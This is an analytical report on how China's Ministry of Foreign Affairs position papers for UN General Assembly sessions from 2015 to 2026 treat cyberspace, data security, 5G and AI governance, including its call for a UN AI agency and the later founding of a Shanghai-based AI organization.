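# Artificial intelligence in China's position papers for the UN General Assembly

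## What the position papers are and which sessions have one

In some years, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes a position paper around the time the United Nations General Assembly opens. The paper sets out Chinese policy across the UN's whole agenda, including regional conflicts, peacekeeping, development, climate, human rights, arms control, the UN budget and, by 2024, artificial intelligence (AI). Here, *session paper* means the ministry's general paper for one yearly session, or an anniversary paper that replaced it.

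All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. It meets in numbered yearly sessions that begin in September. The United Nations' *大会第八十届常会临时议程* (2025), the provisional agenda of the 80th session, scheduled the opening for 3 p.m. on 9 September 2025 in New York. The first items are formalities, such as checking credentials and electing a president and main committee officers. Item 8 is the general debate, about a week of speeches by presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers. The main committees then take up the rest of the agenda by subject and work on draft resolutions. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security.

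The ministry posts its paper on its website before the leaders start to speak, between late August and 19 September in the confirmed cases. It writes mainly for other governments. Much of the text concerns what "the international community" should do, and the ministry released the paper for the 74th session, *China and the United Nations* (2019), in Chinese, English and French. Xinhua, the state news agency, then reported on that paper for a wider public in *China issues position paper on China and the UN* (2019). Other countries write similar documents, such as *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA*, which India's Permanent Mission to the UN issued before the session opened on 8 September 2026.

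A session paper has no legal force, and no other state votes on it or signs it. China can ask the UN to circulate one, as it did in 2020 with its paper on the UN's 75th anniversary. China's ambassador sent that paper to the Secretary-General (Zhang, 2020, *Letter dated 11 September 2020 from the Permanent Representative of China*), and the UN issued it on 16 September as document A/75/349. Circulation gives a text a number and a place in the UN's records, but it does not mean that the Assembly endorses the text. A UN document number does not by itself identify a session paper, because China used the same procedure for a two-page text on Taiwan (*Letter dated 29 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2025).

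Three other kinds of text are easy to confuse with the session papers.

A **speech in the general debate** comes from a political leader, whose rank varies. Foreign Minister Wang (2017), in *Toward Peace and Development for All*, spoke for China at the 72nd session, Premier Li (2025), in *Full text*, at the 80th, and Vice President Han (2026), in *韩正在第81届联大一般性辩论上的讲话*, at the 81st. Yan (2026), in *UN General Assembly begins general debate*, reported that the 81st session's debate opened on 22 September, and Han spoke four days later. A speech has to be selective, and Han's had one sentence on AI, while a position paper has room to go through the agenda point by point.

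A **First Committee statement** comes from officials and covers only disarmament and security. The head of the ministry's arms control department often delivers the main one. Wang Qun did so in 2017, according to CGTN's *China proposes strategies for strengthening global security governance*, and Sun (2025) delivered *Statement at the General Debate by Mr. SUN Xiaobo*. The general debate in that title is the First Committee's own, separate from the one for leaders. China also makes statements on single topics in the First Committee, and its statement on cybersecurity (China, 2025) included a passage on AI.

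A **draft resolution** is a proposal for the Assembly to adopt, so its sponsor writes it in the Assembly's voice. The United Nations' *国际贸易与发展* (2017), a draft on international trade and development that Ecuador submitted to the Second Committee in October 2017, opens with the words "The General Assembly" and recalls a long list of earlier resolutions. Delegates negotiate over such a text and can vote on it. Even after adoption it is normally a recommendation, but it then records a decision of the membership rather than the view of one government. In the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China* (2024), the ministry announced that China would again submit its peaceful-use resolution, which defends access to technology for peaceful purposes against what China calls excessive export controls. Other states had to take a position on the draft resolution itself, but the announcement committed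 them to nothing.

### The papers from 2015 to 2026

Five papers from this period, those of 2016, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2024, count as session papers. The ministry's 2016 paper is titled *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China At the 71st Session*, and its 2018 paper is titled *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China For the 73rd Session*. The State Council's English website dates the 2018 paper 28 August.

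Two more papers are closely related. The ministry's *Position Paper on China's Cooperation with the United Nations* (2021) marks fifty years since the People's Republic took China's UN seat, and is mostly a record of what China has done there. The ministry's *China's Position Paper on the 70th Anniversary of the United Nations* (2015) is a borderline case. It contains numbered recommendations, like the 2020 anniversary paper, but the ministry addressed them to the UN's anniversary year as a whole, whereas in 2020 it tied them to the 75th session. The 2015 text is older than the date on its web page, 21 September, since it refers to a summit "this coming September".

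| Year | Session | Title (PRC = People's Republic of China; UNGA = UN General Assembly) | Date | Status and format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 70th | China's Position Paper on the 70th Anniversary of the United Nations | 21 September (web page) | Related paper; 12 numbered priorities. Separate session paper: not checked |
| 2016 | 71st | Position Paper of the PRC At the 71st Session of the UNGA | 7 September | Session paper; 12 agenda headings |
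| 2017 | 72nd | None found | – | One search in English, one in Chinese |
| 2018 | 73rd | Position Paper of the PRC For the 73rd Session of the UNGA | 28 August | Session paper; 8 priorities and an annex with 14 agenda headings |
| 2019 | 74th | China and the United Nations: Position Paper of the PRC For the 74th Session of the UNGA | 18 September | Session paper; 10 themed sections |
| 2020 | 75th | Position Paper of the PRC On the 75th Anniversary of the United Nations | 10 September | Session paper; numbered points; UN document A/75/349 |
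| 2021 | 76th | Position Paper on China's Cooperation with the United Nations | 22 October | Related paper. Separate session paper: not checked |
| 2022 | 77th | Not checked | – | – |
| 2023 | 78th | Not checked | – | – |
| 2024 | 79th | Position Paper of the PRC for The Summit of the Future and the 79th Session of The UNGA | 19 September | Session paper; 5 themed sections |
| 2025 | 80th | None found | – | Two searches in Chinese |
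| 2026 | 81st | None found | – | Four searches, in Chinese and English |

"None found" in the table means that the searches found no paper, which doesn't prove that the ministry issued none. Proof would take something like a statement that it had skipped a year, and no entry has such evidence. Of the three gaps, 2017 is the least certain because it had only one search in each language. The evidence for 2026 is stronger, but a paper could still exist under an unexpected title, which is why the 2019 paper was nearly missed.

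In June 2026, China's State Council Information Office published *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, which has a chapter on the Global Governance Initiative, Xi Jinping's September 2025 proposal for reforming international institutions. The session papers have a different issuer, and the government did not write this paper for a particular session. It may have made a session paper seem less necessary that autumn, but that is a guess.

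### How the format changed

The ministry's 2016 paper goes through the UN's agenda more or less item by item. It has twelve headings, from UN reform to the International Criminal Court, and the one on regional conflicts alone has seventeen entries. The 2018 paper moves this structure to an annex with fourteen headings, after a general introduction and a list of eight priorities, so some subjects, including cybersecurity, come up twice.

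The 2019 paper is instead built around China's achievements. Its ten sections, with titles such as "Spearheading International Development Cooperation", describe what China has contributed. They cite, for example, the more than 40,000 peacekeepers it has sent since 1989 and the number of countries that have signed Belt and Road agreements. The ministry still makes some demands, but a paper organized this way has no obvious place for a subject on which China has a view and little record of achievement.

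In 2020 the ministry went back to numbered points, in a paper closer to that of 2015 than to that of 2019. The themed essay returned in 2024, with five sections that all begin "With the future in mind, China stays committed to". One section covers science, technology and innovation, which had no section of their own in earlier session papers. This may be partly because the 2024 paper was also for the Summit of the Future, where states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance.

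For these reasons, it is risky to read much into an omission. The International Criminal Court has its own heading in the 2016 and 2018 papers, but the 2019 paper drops the heading and does not cover the court. Nothing suggests that China's view of the court had changed in between. Cybersecurity also lost its heading in 2019 and was reduced to a two-sentence paragraph at the end of the arms control section, but it is hard to believe that China's interest in the subject fell so sharply that year.

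Omissions are more informative when the format stays the same, so the best comparison is between the 2016 and 2018 papers, which have similar lists of regional entries. Ukraine is on the 2016 list but not the 2018 one, which was probably a deliberate omission. It returns in 2024 with a long paragraph. Across the other papers, a change in what the ministry wrote about a subject is decent evidence of a change in position, but the subject's absence is poor evidence.

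### Reading the wording

The English texts are translations, and their wording can change even when the Chinese does not. The English version of Han's 2026 speech (Han 2026, in *Full text*) has "a community with a shared future for humanity", where the 2019 session paper has "mankind". The Chinese phrase is 人类命运共同体 in both Han's speech and the Chinese version of the 2019 paper, the ministry's *中国与联合国*.

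The word 安全 (*ānquán*) is harder to translate, because it means both "safety" (protection against accidents) and "security" (protection against hostile acts). The translators of the 2016 and 2018 papers wrote "nuclear security" in passages on summits and nuclear terrorism, and "nuclear safety" in passages on running nuclear power safely. The distinction is important for AI, where "safety" usually refers to systems that fail or behave in ways their makers did not intend, and "security" to attacks, theft and misuse. In the 2024 paper the ministry supports a UN agency to coordinate "AI development, security and governance". The Chinese word translated as "security" there is very probably 安全, which would also cover accidents, so the English wording is not evidence that the ministry left them out.

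The phrase "main channel" appears often in this report because the ministry uses it to say that states should make international rules on AI chiefly through the UN. In the 2018 paper, the UN is also the main channel for mediation in Syria and for cyberspace rules, the World Trade Organization is the main channel for freeing trade, and an East African regional body is the main channel for mediation in South Sudan. The phrase is a standard way of backing a forum, so its use for AI shows which forum China prefers, but not that the ministry had worked out a special doctrine for AI.

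*China and the United Nations*, a PDF on the ministry's French-language site, is the 2019 paper, but its first page is wrongly labelled "For the 73rd Session", which was the 2018 session. The text refers to the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic, founded in 1949, and gives a count of Belt and Road partners "as of September 2019". The Chinese PDF in the same folder has the right session number, 74. A researcher who trusted the English label would date the change of format a year too early and miss the real 2018 paper, which has a long annex.

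*Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (LAWS) is the UN's term for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, and China has proposed a narrow one. States discuss these weapons in Geneva in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon.

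The UN has set up many groups of governmental experts (GGEs), so a text search for "GGE" or "governmental experts" will turn up the wrong ones. The group in the 2018 and 2024 papers deals with an arms race in outer space, and the one in the 2019 and 2021 papers deals with cybersecurity.

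## 2015 to 2020: cyberspace, data and 5G, but not AI

The ministry published five of these papers between 2015 and 2020, and none of them mentions AI or autonomous weapons. Yet the government had issued a national plan for developing AI in July 2017, and in 2018 the ministry praised a UN document that covers both AI and autonomous weapons. The ministry's writing on new technology in these years was mostly about cyberspace, and later also about data and mobile networks. It repeated several of its arguments about these subjects when it later wrote about AI.

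### 2015 and 2016: rules for the internet

One of the twelve priorities in the 2015 anniversary paper is technology. In the paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called cybersecurity "a strategic issue for national sovereignty, security and development". It asked for international rules "under the aegis of the UN" and a "multilateral" system for governing the internet, meaning one in which governments decide. The United States and its allies have preferred a model in which companies, engineers and civil society groups share in the decisions. The ministry also made a general demand that developing countries get more say in international institutions, but did not yet connect it to technology.

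China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made that connection a year later, in a full section on information and cyber security. It opposed cyber surveillance, cyber attacks and a cyber arms race, and wrote that no country should pursue "cyber hegemony" or use the internet to interfere in another country's affairs. It said that countries should take part in governing cyberspace "on an equal footing", and that developing countries should get more help to narrow the digital divide. The ministry also defended each country's right to choose its own model of cyber regulation and internet policies. That principle protects China's domestic controls on the internet, but it became awkward in 2020, when other governments used their regulatory powers against Chinese companies.

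The arms control section of the 2016 paper covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, non-proliferation and outer space. It has no entry for conventional weapons, where readers would expect to find lethal autonomous weapons, since states discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 2018 paper has the same gap. Both papers therefore omit autonomous weapons as part of a wider omission of conventional arms. China was setting out its views on autonomous weapons in Geneva during the same period.

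### 2018: the disarmament agenda

No paper for 2017 has turned up, so the next is from August 2018. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called cyberspace "an important new frontier" for global governance. The ministry wanted a UN dialogue with more participants, then a code of conduct that everyone could accept, and eventually a regular UN mechanism. In the annex, it also asked for legal instruments against cybercrime and cyberterrorism. It was cautious about existing law, proposing that countries discuss how international law applies in specific fields, allow for the "special characteristics of cyberspace", and reach consensus gradually. This leaves room to argue that old rules do not automatically apply to a new technology.

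The passage closest to AI opens the annex's arms control section, before the part on nuclear weapons. It concerns the disarmament agenda that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had launched in Geneva that May. In *The UN Secretary-General's launch of a new disarmament agenda*, Bauer sorts the agenda's aims into three groups: eliminating weapons of mass destruction, reducing the harm from conventional weapons, and dealing with new military technologies. She notes that earlier Secretaries-General had also pushed for disarmament but had not linked it to new technologies.

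China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs "highly commends" the agenda as a whole, and particularly welcomes its attention to how science and technology affect global security and arms control. In the ministry's view, this encourages countries to start discussions and "preventative diplomacy" early, and so to avoid the outdated path of "development first, disarmament later". Here "development" must mean developing weapons, or the technology for them, rather than economic development, its usual meaning in UN documents. Presumably, states find it easier to agree on limits before they have built a weapon than after they have come to rely on it.

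The agenda, published as the United Nations' *An Agenda for Disarmament* (2019), is much more specific and has a section on keeping humans in control of weapons and AI. Guterres wrote that the technology to deploy autonomous weapons already existed, but that there were "very real doubts" about whether anyone could use them lawfully. He compared them with older automatic weapons, such as landmines and the V-1 flying bombs of the Second World War. Those behave predictably, whereas an autonomous weapon may do things that nobody anticipated or can explain.

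Guterres accepted that better technology might make some weapons more accurate and reduce harm to bystanders. But he thought machines were still far from reliably making the judgments that the laws of war require, such as whether a person is a legitimate target or whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. According to the United Nations text, a growing number of states wanted a preventive ban, while others considered existing law sufficient. All of them seemed to agree that humans must at least oversee the use of force. Guterres asked states to agree quickly on limits to autonomy in weapons, to show restraint in the meantime, and to look at AI in other military systems. He offered to support new measures, "political or legally binding", to keep humans in control of the use of force at all times.

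Chinese officials must have known what the agenda's technology part was about. In the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the work of the Organization*, Guterres summarized the risks as those of "autonomous weapons, artificial intelligence and cyberthreats". China's praise also went beyond routine politeness among the great powers. Bauer found that, of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only China mentioned the agenda in its statement to the First Committee's general debate that autumn.

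Still, the endorsement committed China to little. The UN's library entry for the agenda, the United Nations' *Securing our common future* (2018), describes it as a "non-paper", a diplomatic term for an informal, non-binding document. The ministry welcomed the inclusion of the topic and the idea of early talks, but did not repeat Guterres's call for restraint, his offer to help with binding rules, or his words about human control. The passage is good evidence that China wanted the UN to discuss military uses of new technology early, but only weak evidence of any more definite position.

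China's praise in 2018 also should not count as support for what Guterres proposed later. *UN Secretary-General calls for new international law*, by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports that his *New Agenda for Peace* of 2023 urged states to adopt a treaty by 2026 to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. The 2018 agenda has no such deadline and leaves open whether new measures should be binding.

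One part of the agenda, the spread of "controlled or sensitive items", is in tension with China's usual position. The United Nations text lists it among the dangers of new technology, with 3D printing as an example, and a government could use that concern to justify tighter export controls. In the same annex, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries to balance non-proliferation against peaceful use and to drop "double standards".

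### 2019: two short paragraphs

The 2019 paper contains even less. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported a "widely acceptable" code of conduct for cyberspace under the UN and credited China with a "fundamental role" in the UN's expert group on cybersecurity. In a similar paragraph on outer space, the ministry called for peaceful use and "fair and equitable rules". The paper omits the disarmament agenda, which had opened the arms control section in 2018.

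This time the arms control section does have a paragraph on conventional weapons, where autonomous weapons would have been an obvious topic. The paragraph covers mine clearance instead, including training programmes for more than 40 countries. That fits a paper built around China's achievements, since the talks on autonomous weapons had produced no agreement that China could take credit for.

### 2020: data security and 5G

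Two of the thirteen items in the 2020 paper's plan for the session deal with technology, and the tone is more combative. The reason was a dispute over Chinese suppliers of telecoms equipment, above all Huawei, then the world's largest. Countries were choosing who would build their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. Australia in effect barred Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE in August 2018. In May 2019 the United States began requiring American firms to get a licence to supply Huawei, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips made abroad with American technology. Britain decided in July 2020 that its operators must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The United States was also urging other governments to keep out Chinese network operators, apps and cloud services.

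American officials argued that Chinese law, particularly a 2017 intelligence law, obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services. They said the Chinese government could therefore make a supplier spy on a foreign network or disrupt it. Huawei denied ever doing this and said it would refuse.

The ministry responded with two items, one on data and one on 5G. State media treated them as news: CGTN's *China publishes position paper on post-COVID-19 world order, 5G and data security* (2020) has both in its headline. On data, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposed a Global Initiative on Data Security and listed five main commitments:

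- oppose the use of information technology to damage or steal important data from other states' critical infrastructure;
- act against uses of the technology that endanger personal information, and oppose mass surveillance of other states;
- respect companies' own choice of where to store data, and do not force domestic companies to bring home data that they gathered abroad;
- do not obtain data located in another state through companies or individuals without that state's permission;
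- do not install backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a system, in products or services (this one is for the suppliers).

The last two are close to a direct answer to the charges against Huawei, but the list also serves as a counter-accusation against the United States. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 had exposed American mass surveillance abroad, and the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, lets US authorities demand data that American companies store in other countries. China's own record on data storage was mixed, because its Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep certain data gathered in China inside the country. That rule does not conflict with the list's ban on forcing companies to bring overseas data home, but it is harder to reconcile with the broader promise to respect companies' choices.

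The bigger weakness is that the ministry's list includes no inspections, reporting or penalties to verify or enforce the commitments. A government that feared secret orders from Beijing to Huawei would have little reason to feel safer because Beijing had promised not to give them. Zhang had the paper circulated at the UN, but that did not make the commitments binding.

In the 5G item, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called 5G security "a technical issue". It concluded from this that assessments should rest on "facts and science", that the market and the companies involved should decide who gets access, and that governments should treat all suppliers alike. It also said that no government should "abuse the notion of national security to exclude or restrict a particular company".

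Most of the argument depends on that first claim, which I think is the weakest part. Engineers can test equipment for flaws, and if flaws were the only problem, the ministry would have a good case for equal treatment. But the critics worried mainly about who could give orders to the supplier, and testing equipment today can't show what a later software update might contain. Still, the ministry had a fair point that a government can raise this worry against any company from a rival country without showing that the company did anything wrong.

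### The arguments that came back with AI

China favours making rules at the UN in all five papers, but in practice it has also written first drafts itself. The technology items of 2020 do not name the UN as the place to write the rules. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for rules that reflect the views of "the majority of countries", put forward its own initiative as a contribution, and called on governments and companies to support it directly. China took a similar route in October 2023 with the Global AI Governance Initiative, its statement of principles on AI.

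The demand for a voice for developing countries is clearest in the 2018 annex. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote there that new rules for "cyberspace, outer space or polar regions" should reflect the interests of emerging markets and developing countries, "to ensure their space for development". AI is not on this list, but it could plausibly be added. China has its own stake in this demand, since the same annex calls it the largest developing country. In 2020 the ministry added that developing countries make up four-fifths of the UN's members. Moving a subject to the UN, where each state has one vote, therefore helps give them the voice that China asks for.

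The complaint about national security came last, in 2020, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" to restrict normal development and cooperation in information technology. It has roots in the mentions of double standards in the non-proliferation entries of 2016 and 2018, but those concern weapons of mass destruction. The word "overstretching" implies that some restrictions are legitimate, but the ministry did not say how to tell which, or how the complaint fits with its 2016 position that every country may choose its own model of cyber regulation. Britain could have quoted that position to defend its decision on Huawei. China's best answer would be that the right to regulate does not include singling out one country's companies. The ministry came close to saying so when it asked for equal treatment. It ended the 5G item by saying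 that 5G, "like other technologies", "belongs to mankind", a claim broad enough to cover AI.

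## 2021 to 2026: AI governance enters the papers

China's Foreign Ministry still did not mention AI in its October 2021 paper on cooperation with the UN. The first confirmed mention dates from September 2023, but the ministry may have mentioned AI earlier if it issued a paper for the 2022 session. In 2024 the ministry asked for an AI agency under the UN. Its main texts of 2025 do not repeat that request. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded a Shanghai-based AI organization outside the UN.

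### From silence to a paragraph

In the 2021 paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed emerging areas in which China had helped to negotiate international rules: "cyber, deep sea, polar regions (Arctic and Antarctic), outer space and anti-corruption". AI is not on the list, although China had published a code of AI ethics that year. The UN had so far done little on civilian AI for the ministry to report. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted the first global text on the subject, a recommendation on AI ethics, a month after the paper.

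The 2021 paper repeats the 2018 argument that countries should balance non-proliferation against the peaceful use of technology, which later mattered for AI. This time the ministry also asked the UN to discuss it. That autumn China submitted the first version of its peaceful-use resolution to the General Assembly, which adopted it in December, although the United States and most of its allies voted against it.

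AI first appeared in the papers in the *Proposal of the People's Republic of China on the Reform and Development* (2023), a long document on global governance from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry released it on 13 September 2023, eight days after the 78th session opened, according to Zhang's China Daily article *Beijing plays constructive role for better global governance* (2023). Its title does not include the words "position paper", but an introduction in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, *China's proposal on reform and development of global governance* (2023), describes it as China's position paper for that session, so it is in effect the 2023 session paper.

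The ministry mentioned AI in three places. It named AI as one of the "new frontiers of global governance", alongside the deep sea, the polar regions, outer space and cyberspace. In the human rights section it wrote that AI's effects on human rights "should receive due attention". And it gave AI a paragraph of its own, asking for:

- a "people-centered approach", "AI for good", "emphasis on development and priority for ethics";
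- the UN as the main channel, with a greater voice for developing countries;
- "widely accepted" frameworks, standards and norms;
- AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", with benefits for all countries.

Much of this was already Chinese policy. ETO AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023) summarizes a speech that China's UN ambassador gave to the Security Council that July. The speech's principles included ethics, safety, human control and equal access.

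In the passage just before the AI paragraph, the ministry also warned against overstretching national security, a complaint it had made about 5G in 2020. This time it also criticized "small yards with high fences". American officials used almost the same phrase for their policy of strictly guarding a narrow set of technologies, and in October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

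A month later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which is more detailed and contains eleven suggestions. Xi Jinping announced it at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, and China had it circulated at the UN through its mission's *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). On safety, the ministry asked for testing and assessment based on a system's level of risk. It also asked developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. Other suggestions cover privacy, discrimination and ethical review.

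Other parts of the Initiative are more political. The ministry wanted suppliers of AI products to obey the laws of the countries where they sell them, and it opposed using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. It supported open-source AI and opposed "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries' AI. The last suggestion introduced the idea of a UN body, but China supported only "discussions" about setting one up.

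### The 2024 paper, clause by clause

In the 2024 session paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs devoted five sentences to AI, apart from its requests for the Global Digital Compact. The first restates the Initiative, saying that countries should develop AI in a "people-centered" way and make sure that it "always works to advance human civilization". It's hard to imagine a government disagreeing with this. The ministry did not say who decides what counts as an advance, and it's hard to see how anyone would show that China had broken this promise.

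In the same sentence, China tells countries to prioritize "both development and security". The Chinese version, which Huanqiu's *中国出席联合国未来峰会和第79届联合国大会立场文件* reproduces, uses 并重, "equal weight". This principle rules out both treating safety as an afterthought and stopping development for the sake of safety. It gives no guidance when the two conflict, such as when a developer must decide whether to delay a profitable but risky model.

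The "priority for ethics" of 2023 is gone, as are the words "safe, reliable and controllable" and the sentence on AI and human rights. I would not infer a change of policy from this. At a UN meeting on AI a few days later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi insisted that AI be "safe and controllable" and remain under human control, according to the translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

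The ministry next asked all countries to carry out the General Assembly's resolution on AI capacity-building, A/RES/78/311. China had proposed the resolution, 143 states sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus in July 2024, according to *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题"新兴技术"下的发言* (2024), a statement by China's delegation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The ministry did not mention an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the Assembly had adopted by consensus in March 2024.

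China can point to more action on this AI clause than on any other. Its delegation described an action plan with ten measures in areas such as infrastructure, training and data. China and the UN Secretariat also held a workshop in Shanghai within two months of the vote, with participants from nearly 40 countries. The training has been small in scale, though. A June 2025 course for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had 39 trainees from 28 countries, according to a later statement by China's delegation to the OPCW, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9"新兴技术"下所作发言*. Computing power costs far more than courses, and in the 2024 paper the ministry set no sum, deadline or measure for closing the "AI gap".

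China also promised "dialogue and cooperation with all parties" on governance frameworks based on broad consensus and "full respect for policies and practices of different countries". Like the ministry's 2016 principle on internet rules, the clause on respect protects China's domestic controls. It could also protect an American decision to regulate AI lightly. The clause would be difficult to apply to risks that cross borders, where a common rule is useful because it overrides some national practices.

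The final sentence describes the UN as the "main channel" and makes a new request, for "an international AI governance agency under the U.N. framework". China had moved from supporting talks about such a body to supporting its establishment. The Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative has 讨论成立, "discuss establishing", while the 2024 text has only 成立, "establish". The English wording also changed from "institution" to "agency", but both words translate 机构, so this change does not indicate a grander body.

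The agency's only task would be to "coordinate" major AI issues. That suggests a weaker body than the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, but the ministry did not specify the proposed agency's powers, membership or funding. It could have meant a new specialized agency or a small office in the Secretariat. China committed itself to supporting the idea, but not to accepting any decisions the agency might make.

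A separate paragraph covers the peaceful-use resolution and does not name AI. Others could check within months whether China kept its promise to resubmit the resolution. "Peaceful" is hard to apply as a test because the same chips can train a model for reading medical scans or one for planning air strikes, and a government that restricts exports will usually say it is worried about the second. As in 2020, the ministry did not say how to tell which restrictions go too far.

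### What the UN agreed to

The ministry requested common standards on data security for the Global Digital Compact, as well as a global dialogue and intergovernmental negotiations on AI governance. States adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the ministry's paper. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future. Just Security, an American law and policy site, describes the Pact as a non-binding agreement with 56 "actions".

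China got the dialogue it wanted when states agreed in the Compact to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly settled the details in an August 2025 resolution. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policy. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, alongside existing UN events.

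That is weak evidence of Chinese influence, because drafts of the Compact had included a dialogue since the spring. The ministry was partly asking for something it knew was coming, and it had not asked for the scientific panel.

The Compact did not start intergovernmental negotiations on AI rules or create the UN agency. Diplomats spent months negotiating the 2025 resolution, but those talks were about how the two new bodies would work. Negotiations on rules can end in obligations, while the dialogue exists for governments, companies and others to exchange views. On data, the Compact asked a UN commission to set up a working group on data governance, which falls well short of common security standards.

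China welcomed the 2025 resolution. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, delivered at the launch of the dialogue in New York, Ma (2025) called it "a significant step forward in global AI governance".

### 2025 and 2026: does the UN agency survive?

With no session paper found for 2025 or 2026, the question has to rest on other official texts.

| Text | Date | Who should govern AI |
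|---|---|---|
| Proposal on global governance | September 2023 | UN as main channel; no agency |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Supports discussions on a UN institution |
| Session paper | September 2024 | UN as main channel; supports establishing a UN agency |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | UN as main channel; supports the panel and the dialogue; no agency |
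| Concept paper on the Global Governance Initiative | September 2025 | Central role for the UN; AI a priority area; no agency |
| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Founds an independent intergovernmental organization |

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Most of its thirteen points are about spreading the technology: AI in industry, data centres and clean power, open-source communities, shared data and energy efficiency. One point covers safety, with risk assessments, emergency response and ways of tracing AI services. The point on carrying out the Global Digital Compact would have been a natural place to repeat the call for a UN agency, but there the ministry supported only the panel and the dialogue.

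China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that same month, though the Action Plan does not mention it. In the autumn, China proposed an "AI+" international cooperation initiative. The chemical weapons delegation listed both proposals, then offered to cooperate on using AI across industries.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released the *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) five weeks after the Action Plan. AI appears in it twice, once as an example of a governance gap and once in a list of priorities with climate, trade, cyberspace, outer space and international finance. The ministry wrote that reform does not mean creating "another framework outside the current international system".

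Less than a year later, China created the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Preparations were under way by 17 June 2026, when the State Council Information Office presented its white paper on global governance, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the signatories of the 16 July founding agreement included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, and WAICO was still settling its leadership in August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

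The Chinese business news outlet Caixin Global (2026) says the organization operates outside the UN system. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), calls it independent but adds that it follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

This fits poorly with the ministry's words of September 2025. China could reply that the "current international system" includes bodies outside the UN, such as the World Trade Organization, and that a "main" channel allows for others. China also has the support of António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. In a speech reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls the new body a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative. Still, the body's 37 countries are fewer than a fifth of the UN's members. Guterres said in the same speech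 that every nation needs a seat at the table, and an organization that countries choose to join cannot provide that unless many more do.

China has not renounced the idea of a UN agency, but it no longer seems to be pursuing it. In November 2025 it sent the 2023 Initiative, which first raised the idea, to a UN commission as its contribution on AI, so the Initiative was still current policy (Chinese government, *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme*, 2025). One likely reason for not pressing the request is that the UN had just created two AI bodies, and asking for a third would have seemed premature. Another is opposition from the United States, which told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralized international control of AI. The UN was also short of money, which made it a bad time to propose a new agency. Han (2026), in *Address by Chinese Vice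 President Han Zheng at general debate*, asked that UN reform not "merely cut its budgets and mandates".

Han also did not seem to focus on rule-making for AI. He discussed AI under development, where he called for narrowing the digital divide. He named "cyberspace, outer space and polar regions" as areas where governance rules need improvement. These were the same three areas as in the 2018 session paper, although the ministry had added AI to its own list in 2023.

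### Is the vagueness deliberate?

Dominik Mierzejewski and Martyna Sulima Samujłło, who study Chinese diplomacy at the University of Łódź in Poland, think China is deliberately vague about AI. For *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), they collected 794 documents in Chinese from 2024 and 2025, mainly speeches by China's diplomats at the UN. They labelled passages by theme and counted how often themes occurred together. AI made up 322 of the 8,451 labelled passages, or 3.8%. It overlapped with other themes 412 times. Development accounted for 40% of these overlaps, governance for 29% and security for 13%, while criticism of the West accounted for only seven overlaps.

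Some argue that China leaves terms like "fairness" and "people-centred development" undefined so that it can win over many developing countries without accepting legal standards or enforcement. The vagueness also lets China regulate AI at home as it likes.

The counts show which topics Chinese diplomats connect with AI. They don't measure precision, so they can't show that the language is vague, let alone deliberately vague. The study also didn't compare China with other countries. Without that comparison, the simpler explanation is that documents of this kind are always general, because they cover everything from Gaza to youth policy and are meant to win agreement from as many governments as possible.

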